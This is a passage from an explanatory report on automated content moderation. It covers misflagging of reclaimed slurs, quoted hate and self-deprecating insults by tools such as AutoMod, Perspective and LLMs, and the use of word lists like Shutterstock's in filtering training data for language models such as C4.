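The researchers then read 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain and judged what had caused each one. Profanity was the main cause in only 2% to 6% of cases, depending on the service. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group accounted for 6% to 27%, and slurs for 5% to 23%. In up to 13% of cases, the researchers thought the message was hateful and had been mislabeled in the dataset.

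These percentages are far below the 73% of AutoMod's false positives on DynaHate that contained profanity, but the figures come from different messages and measure different things. The 73% counts every false positive in which Llama detected a swear word, while Hartmann and colleagues looked at what had triggered the flag. A harmless DynaHate message may contain both "fucking" and "Muslims", and with only the discrimination filters switched on, "Muslims" could have triggered the flag. Profanity may therefore have caused fewer of AutoMod's errors than the 73% suggests.

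### Changes since the audit

Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before they published them. Twitch doesn't appear to have replied in public.

Twitch has changed AutoMod since then. In 2025, Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* reported on a new tool that lets streamers type in a phrase and see whether their settings would allow, hold or block it. A streamer could use it to find out that AutoMod flags "strong independent bitches", but only if they thought to test that phrase.

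The larger change is "smart detection", a model that learns from what moderators do. It was still in beta during the audit, and the researchers left it out because it needs human moderators. On May 30, 2026, Twitch's *Community First* (2026) announced that the company was adding it to AutoMod and said it "understands context and nuance". The model updates whenever a moderator takes action.

This could help with friendly swearing, since moderators who keep approving a channel's favourite insult would teach the model that it is harmless there, but they could also teach it their own prejudices. The announcement gives no error rates, so the only detailed public measurements of AutoMod are from the version Twitch was running in winter 2024–25.

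## Reclaimed slurs, quoted slurs and insults aimed at oneself

AutoMod flagged a sentence whose speakers call themselves "strong independent bitches", and filters make the same mistake with much worse words. Some gay people use anti-gay slurs among friends, people repeat slurs to object to them, and people call themselves idiots after making a mistake. To let such messages through, a filter needs information about who is speaking, what they think of the words they repeat, or whom they are insulting. Language models handle quoted hate fairly well when given an explanation of quotation. Reclaimed slurs are harder, partly because even members of the insulted group disagree about them.

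### Who can reclaim a slur

When people reclaim a slur, they take a word that others have used against their group and use it without contempt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members use the word with each other as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable from outsiders.

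Belonging to the group a slur targets doesn't settle whether someone may use it. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven people about slurs for groups they belonged to. One, who is trans, did not use the f-slur (an anti-gay slur) because it seemed to belong to gay men. Another said that the "-er" spelling of the n-word signals malice more strongly and that Black speakers more often reclaim the "-a" spelling.

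### Slurs in 39,811 Reddit comments

For *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected Reddit comments that contained the n-word, the f-slur or the t-slur, which insults transgender people. The comments came from forums that supported the groups these slurs target, forums that attacked them and general forums. Twenty annotators labelled the comments in pairs, with partners chosen to differ as much as possible in ethnicity, gender and sexuality.

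| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed, such as quotation, discussion or counterspeech | 16,729 | 42.0% |
| Another meaning, such as a car's transmission | 1,998 | 5.0% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% |

A list of these three slurs would be right about half the time, compared with about 15% for swear words in tweets. But Kurrek and colleagues chose the forums to get a wide range of uses, so the 52% is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole.

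People who quoted or discussed a slur outnumbered those who reclaimed one by about 30 to 1. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because the researchers searched for the "-er" spelling of the n-word, and only 0.16% of the comments containing it, or about 20, were reclaimed uses.

The annotators also had trouble recognising reclamation, because they saw each comment without its thread. They disagreed on 68% of the comments eventually labelled "reclaimed", compared with 9% of those labelled "derogatory". Kurrek and colleagues then used the thread and the user's history to recheck 100 "derogatory" comments from a forum where trans people parody discussions of trans topics, and 44 of the new labels differed from the originals. Comments on a parody forum are especially hard to judge in isolation, so the error rate in the whole collection is presumably lower.

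Perspective did no better without this information. The researchers ran it on 100 random comments of each type, and it scored the reclaimed and quoted slurs about as high as the derogatory ones. It gave a score above 0.93 to a comment saying that a crush "makes me feel like a silly [f-slur] all over again".

### The same words from an insider and an outsider

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the speaker's identity matters in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They picked 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur without apparent contempt, but Detoxify had scored the tweet as highly toxic. They then replaced the slur in each tweet with each of eight words, to make texts such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker".

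Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts, with two assigned to each. They called 15.5% harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not.

The definition of harm exaggerates this gap because nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders. An insider's post could count as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. Even so, annotators called four fifths of the outsiders' texts harmful, which few would have done if the author's identity had hardly mattered to them.

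The researchers gave the same texts to language models. The table shows the estimated share of the harmless texts that two of the models flagged when the author was an insider, based on the published precision and recall.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of harm | 81% | 70% |
| The definition, the author's group membership and four worked examples | 37% | 21% |

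LLaMA 2 needed the worked examples. When the prompt only added that the author was a member of the group, its results hardly changed.

Dorn and colleagues emphasise that the models did worst on texts with signs that an insider wrote them, such as "some of us". No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these. But judging by the recall figures, only 15 of the 464 texts appear to have been harmful, and F1 is bound to be low when so few are. By a similar estimate, LLaMA 2 flagged about 45% of the harmless texts in this group, compared with 70% for all texts, so the models did make some use of the clues, though far too little.

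The models also relied too much on the slur itself. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but at most 5% in the annotators' judgments.

### Labels that the community disputes

Results were worse in a newer study, Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which gave eight systems 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-slur or "bitch". Four of the systems were general language models, including GPT-4o, and four were moderation tools. Agreement between the systems' output and the majority vote of annotators from the groups concerned ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

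About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program could get 59% right by always answering "reclaimed". Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, which was built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. All eight systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the test is weak evidence about the best current models.

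Chance and Chang found that the systems agreed least with the annotators' majority vote on the n-word, and conclude that the failures fall most heavily on Black users. That may be true, but these labels can't establish it, because the annotators also disagreed with each other. Chance and colleagues, who collected the labels for their earlier study, report a Krippendorff's alpha on whether a use was reclaimed of 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-slur and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems' agreement with the majority vote followed the same order. If annotators agree no more than they would by labeling at random, a model can't predict their majority vote well, however well it recognizes reclaimed uses.

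A comparison with Perspective is more informative because it measured the tool's scores against the share of annotators who would report a post, instead of against a single right answer. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to that share when annotators assumed the author wasn't Black (an average difference of 0.14) than when they assumed the author was Black (0.42).

Adding definitions to the prompt helped four of the six systems that could accept them and made the other two worse. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the Google moderation model's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to a general drop in the model's scores, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse. But scores fell about twice as much for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the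 statement may also have helped the model tell the two apart a little.

Another approach is to estimate whether the speaker is LGBTQ+. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that does this from a tweet and its author's profile, then uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs. This supplies the missing information, but Chance and colleagues oppose it because it supports surveillance. Their objection is strong, because a platform that predicts which users are gay holds a list that would endanger some of them in countries that punish homosexuality.

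### Five reviews of one Instagram post

Moderators sometimes misjudge a post even when the speaker has given them all the information they need. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, considered such a case in 2022. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic slur for effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the author did not "condone or encourage" these words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

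Five moderators reviewed the post in turn, as the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) recounts.

| Review | Reason for the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user reported nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A user reported sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The author appealed | Restored |
| 4 | A user reported hate speech | Removed again |
| 5 | The author appealed again | Removal upheld |

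Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice it and asked for a further review. The Board called the removals a clear error. The post used slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and quoted hate speech to condemn it, both of which Meta's rules allowed.

All five moderators spoke fluent Arabic, but Meta's detailed guidance for them was in English. Their reasons are unknown because Meta didn't ask moderators to record them. Meta did say that the removals were based on particular words in the pictures, including at least one on its slur list, so people can evidently misuse a word list as badly as a program can.

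Repeated reports make such errors more likely. The author said homophobic trolls reported the account's posts in large numbers. If each reviewer has a one in ten chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, a post reviewed independently five times has a 41% chance of being removed at least once.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate its guidance into Arabic and explain how it creates, enforces and audits its slur lists, which differ by market. After the Board took the case, Meta removed "zamel" from its Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. That makes sense if the word is an insult mainly there, but it doesn't help Moroccans who want to reclaim it. In a later case, the Board found that Meta had again failed to recognise an empowering use, although the caption mentioned "infinite queer beauty".

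### Quoting hate to oppose it

The Arabic post also illustrates what philosophers call the distinction between use and mention. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. People can mention a slur or a hateful claim to report it, discuss it or object to it. Replies that oppose hate, known as counterspeech, often repeat what they oppose.

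In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether filters flag such replies. They had the systems classify hateful statements and experts' replies to them as hate speech or not. One statement reads "Jews are born greedy", and the reply explains that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes".

| System | Counterspeech flagged | Hate missed |
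|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22.4% |

To teach GPT-4 the distinction, the researchers defined use and mention in the prompt and told the model that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. They also included solved examples and asked the model to reason step by step. The examples alone reduced the errors on counterspeech to 5.0%, and the definition and instruction alone to 5.4%. The published percentages suggest that the full prompt cut the number of wrongly flagged replies from 23 to 4, while the number of hateful statements caught fell from 67 to 65. This improvement was much larger than definitions achieved for reclaimed slurs. A quoted claim usually comes with words that reject it, whereas a reclaimed slur may come with nothing that identifies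 the speaker.

Quotation marks are a poor substitute for reading those words. GPT-4 flagged 2 of the 7 replies that contained quotation marks and 6 of the 83 that didn't, apparently because people quote more severe language word for word. These numbers are small, but GPT-4 also made more errors on replies with quotation marks in a larger test on false claims about vaccines. A rule exempting everything between quotation marks would be easy to program but unreliable, because people often leave the marks out online and anyone could add them to an insult.

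The experts' replies were also unusually polite. One Reddit comment in Kurrek and colleagues' data says that the t-slur "is a slur and youre ignorant as hell". Perspective gave it a score of 0.953, which the researchers count as a mistake. It is a mistake if the slur caused the high score, but the comment also insults someone, and a platform that bans attacks on people could reasonably remove it.

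Hostile counterspeech may be common. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied 104 hateful Reddit forums and found that counterspeech was less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than the forums' other comments. But they measured toxicity with Perspective, so some of that difference may come from counterspeech that only repeats the hateful words. They also found that newcomers who had posted hate speech were less likely to keep posting in the forum if someone replied with counterspeech. A filter that removes these replies may therefore help the forum keep those newcomers.

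### Developers who call themselves stupid

Programmers often insult themselves in messages to colleagues. They write "Maybe a stupid question" to ask for help modestly, and "stupid me" to admit a mistake. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, tested five detectors on such messages. They labelled 6,533 comments from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes, and 4,140 messages from Gitter, a chat service for developers.

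The benchmark's rules did not count words such as "stupid" and "idiot" as toxic when writers aimed them at themselves or their own work. Swearing always counted as toxic, so "I fucked up" was toxic but "stupid me" was not. The benchmark therefore partly tests how well a detector enforces a ban on swearing.

The table compares Perspective with STRUDEL, a detector made for developers, and with two neural networks trained on Jigsaw's comments. The last two rows show the same networks after Sarker and colleagues retrained them on developers' messages.

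| Detector | Code review: precision | Code review: recall | Gitter: precision | Gitter: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 40% | 76% | 71% | 81% |
| STRUDEL | 35% | 86% | 63% | 88% |
| DPCNN | 71% | 29% | 90% | 51% |
| BFS (a version of BERT) | 66% | 25% | 89% | 52% |
| DPCNN, retrained | 88% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| BFS, retrained | 78% | 69% | 84% | 88% |

Three in five of Perspective's flags on code review comments were wrong. The projects should see a similar rate in practice, because the sample included every comment, out of about 1.3 million, that Perspective had scored above 0.5. The recall measured for Perspective is probably too high, because the researchers labelled only a small share of the comments with lower scores.

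The false alarms had several causes. Most of the tools wrongly flagged technical terms, such as "kill" for stopping a program and "dead code" for code that never runs. Most also flagged every message with "stupid", "dumb" or "idiot", including those in which people were insulting themselves. Sarker and colleagues don't say how many false alarms came from each cause.

If an operator deleted these words from the list, the filter would miss "YOU MUST BE A BIG FOOL" and, without "kill", "go kill yourself", both of which developers wrote. Similarly, STRUDEL replaces words that are unusually common among programmers with neutral ones before it measures politeness. It still had lower precision than Perspective, perhaps because it also uses Perspective's score for the unchanged text.

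Retraining worked much better, and nearly nine in ten of the retrained DPCNN's flags on code review were correct. The scores cover all kinds of toxicity together, so they don't show how well the networks learned to recognise modesty.

To recognize an insult aimed at oneself, Sarker and colleagues say, a detector must identify the target of the word. Pronouns help with "stupid me" but not with "this function is stupid". That comment is self-deprecating if the writer also wrote the function, and an insult if a colleague did. A code review system records who wrote each change, so a filter could check authorship without guessing about anyone's identity.

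The same exemption would not be safe for slurs. Kurrek and colleagues class a self-deprecating slur as derogatory, as when someone agrees that he looks "like a [f-slur]". He is insulting himself, but the joke depends on the idea that looking gay is shameful.

### False claims and real hurt

Every exception for friendly or critical uses gives abusers something to imitate. A user can pretend to belong to a group, or present an insult as a quotation. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mentioned language to hide what they mean, and that some use counterspeech to harass opponents. Dorn's annotators judged the same words very differently depending on who wrote them, but on most platforms a moderator cannot check who is behind an account.

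Meta's rule required users to make their intention clear or risk removal. But the Oversight Board said that a statement of intent, while it should alert a moderator to a possible exception, is not always necessary or sufficient. Moderators can also look at whom the slur describes. Dorn's annotators were more likely to find an insider's post harmful when it applied the slur to someone else or to a group. This clue is usually in the text and doesn't require anyone to prove who they are, but it would also count against friends who greet each other with a slur.

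A reclaimed slur can hurt people even when the speaker is sincere. Advocacy groups told the Oversight Board that some listeners may still hear the word as a slur. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and the annotators' agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.17 to 0.20. One person they interviewed was unsure whether removing a post to spare one reader would be worth the harm to people using the word for their own reasons.

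Letting each reader choose which words to hide avoids making one decision for everyone, but it still relies on a word list. Chance and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a participant objected to a setting for hiding the n-word, because African American users who wanted to avoid racist abuse would also lose messages in which their friends used the word affectionately.

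## A word list used to clean training text for language models

Developers also use word lists to choose training text for language models. When researchers at Google built C4, a collection of 365 million web pages, they excluded every page that contained any word from a public list. This removed about 30 million pages. When other researchers sorted a sample of these by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. A list does more damage here than in chat because a single match removes a whole page, with hundreds of words.

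### A list made for search suggestions

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, a study of how best to train language models. They started with the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of its text was menus, error messages, duplicates and other clutter, so they cleaned it with simple rules. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They say they removed both code and offensive language because these were unlikely to help with the tasks they wanted to test, such as translation and answering questions.

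The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. In the notes published with it, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company says it uses the words to filter search suggestions and recommendations. It chooses them by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admits that the answer is subjective. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a study of language models' vocabularies, counts 403 words on the list. They include "porn", "sex" and several slurs.

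This approach is sensible for search suggestions, where listing a harmless word by mistake only means that customers have to type it in full. In C4, the same mistake removes whole pages from the text a model learns from. A page about sex discrimination law, for example, would probably be removed because it can hardly avoid the word "sex".

The makers of mC4, a multilingual successor to C4, copied the rule and used the same list, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

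### What the list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list. It counts tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. The table's last row and last column are calculated from those counts.

| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
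| With the word list (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the pages it removed were more than three times as long as the ones it left.

To find out what those pages were about, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 and had a program sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

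The other 69% of the pages included some clusters that corresponded to hate speech, and a largely sexual cluster can include harmless pages. Nobody labelled the pages one by one, so the list's precision is unknown, but probably about a third of the pages it flagged were sexual.

Dodge and colleagues also checked 22 identity terms and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were more closely associated with removal than words for race and ethnicity. They then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Most of the removals in this small sample were therefore defensible, but the harmless pages included some about same-sex marriage.

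The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on tweets.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

As with the tweets, the program may mistake listed words for signs of a dialect and so exaggerate the gap. The rates also don't show how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless. Their average, weighted by the number of pages, is about 6.3%, which doesn't quite match the 7.6% from the page counts. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 42% against 6%.

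Only 0.07% of the pages in C4 are in African American English by this measure. Without the list, the share would have been about 0.11%, so the list made an existing shortage worse.

The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model that Raffel and colleagues trained. The vocabulary's word pieces came from the cleaned text, in which "sex" never appears, so T5 has to process the word as "s" followed by "ex".

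### How one match removes a long page

The effect of length is easy to calculate if every word in a text has the same small probability p of being on the list, and if the words are independent of each other. A text of n words then stays in the collection only if all n words miss the list, so

chance of removal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table assumes that one word in 10,000 is on the list.

| Text | Words | Chance of removal |
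|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 5 | 0.05% |
| Typical web page | 500 | 4.9% |
| Long article | 1,400 | 13% |
| Long report | 10,000 | 63% |
| Novel | 80,000 | 99.97% |

In this example, the novelist and the person in the chat use listed words at the same low rate, but the novel has 16,000 times as many words, so it is more likely to contain a listed one.

Words on a real page are not independent. A page that contains one listed word often contains several, because they fit its subject or style. Matches are therefore concentrated on fewer pages than the formula assumes, and the formula overstates the risk for most other pages. The value of p might be close to zero for a page about tax returns, while it is very high for a page about safe sex. But among pages of the same kind, longer ones are still more likely to contain a match.

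The length of the pages missing from C4 fits this account but has another possible explanation. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pages in C4 that Perspective scored as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average page. Some of the removed pages may therefore be long because sexual or abusive pages tend to be long.

A match is also weaker evidence about a long text. In "fuck yeah", the listed word is half the message, but on a 1,400-word page, one match is less than 0.1% of the text. A rule based on the share of listed words would largely remove the effect of length, but it would still flag a medical page with many anatomical terms as obscene.

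### Whether the missing pages matter

The best argument for the list is that searching pages for 403 words takes far less computation than running a neural network on each one, and Dodge and colleagues count 1.1 billion English pages in the crawl before cleaning. Some filtering also has a clear purpose, because a model trained on text that includes toxic pages will learn some of the structure of toxic language, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out. In the training data of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, 4.3% of the documents had a Perspective score of at least 0.5.

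A developer with plenty of text can also lose some harmless pages without running short. Raffel and colleagues trained their standard model on about 34 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of what was left in C4. Another 42 billion tokens in C4 would not have changed how much text the model saw. This argument is weaker for later models, many of which train on trillions of tokens. It also applies only to the amount of text, and the list didn't remove pages at random.

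Longpre and colleagues tested the list by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered in different ways. They compared each model with one trained on a version not filtered with the word list. They measured how often the models produced toxic text and how well they recognised it after further training on labelled examples.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxicity |
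|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |

Filtering with the list made the model less toxic. With 25 attempts at each non-toxic prompt, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 31.8%. But filtering with Perspective at the 0.7 threshold reduced toxicity almost as much overall while removing a third less text. On the Pile, another large text collection, the list removed 29% of the text and reduced toxic output by 28%, while Perspective removed 19% and reduced it by 27%.

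The comparison favored Perspective because the researchers also used it to score the models' output. Perspective tends to score any profanity as toxic, so part of the measured improvement may come from models that no longer swear at all, even cheerfully.

In the same study, a Perspective filter that kept 76% of C4 lowered question-answering scores by 2.0% on average, and by 3.3% on biomedical questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of text may be the reason. But a quality filter, which kept pages that resembled books and Wikipedia, left only 73% of the text and raised the average score by 1.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that what a filter removes matters more than how much it removes. The study doesn't report question-answering scores for the word list, so it is unknown whether the list did similar harm by removing medical pages.

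Even removing text that is really toxic may have a drawback. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. With more 4chan text, the models got better at detecting toxicity but also produced more of it. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic, using methods including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

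| Treatment after training | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. When more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again. The researchers say they have definitively answered whether to filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim for an experiment with small models and one forum. But developers now routinely adjust models after their initial training, so a filter that makes a model less toxic before those adjustments may not make the finished model less toxic.

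These averages don't show who loses most. Dodge and colleagues expect models to perform worse on text by and about the groups whose pages the list removes, and they recommend against using such lists on web text. Research on other ways of removing toxic text supports them. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two 2021 studies in which cleaning the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities.

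### What developers use now

Some developers have kept word lists. *Fietje*'s developer (2024) dropped every document containing a word from a strict list when preparing training text for the Dutch language model. The list included "verdomme" (damn) and "zak", which can be an insult but also means "bag". The developer argued that wide coverage of bad words was worth some false positives because Fietje continued the training of an existing model and needed only high-quality text. In the documentation, the developer promises other methods, such as automatic classification, for future versions.

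*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that blocked a whole website if the share of its pages with listed expressions was above 0.005, which presumably means 0.5%. If six pages on a 1,000-page site contained listed expressions, the rule would also remove the other 994. The developers knew they were blocking many harmless sites and accepted this to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models.

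Another option is to list web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that the developers of the 2022 version of OSCAR, a multilingual collection, identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses. Such a list would not flag a medical page that contains "sex" unless the page's address was on it.

More recent projects use classifiers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, found eight types of filtering for harmful content. For *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss language model, the developers trained a toxicity classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. One of their two sources of training examples has labels for violence and abuse and for bias based on race, gender, religion or ability, but none for swearing.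 Because the percentage removed is fixed, if only 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of those removed will be harmless.

A word list can also be used to select documents for a classifier to check. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, sent documents with at least two listed terms to a classifier, which judged their content, and kept the rest. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a 1,400-word document has a 0.9% chance of two or more matches, compared with 13% for at least one. Most documents never reached the classifier, and the filtering took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. This method keeps most of the computing savings of a word list, and harmless pages that contain listed terms can still be kept. For toxicity, though, it would still miss abusive pages that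 contain no listed words.

A filter can also remove only part of a page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens to try to keep medical knowledge out of a model. This reduced the model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to its other abilities. If the method also works for toxicity, a filter could remove one insult from a long article and keep the rest.

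Classifiers also make mistakes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared Shutterstock's list with another word list and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. One classifier, from the open collection Dolma, flagged a sentence about how to examine warts, but the other three filters let the sentence through.

The list had a clearer bias, however. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for the web. The students also judged single sentences, whereas C4's rule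 would have removed the whole page around each match.
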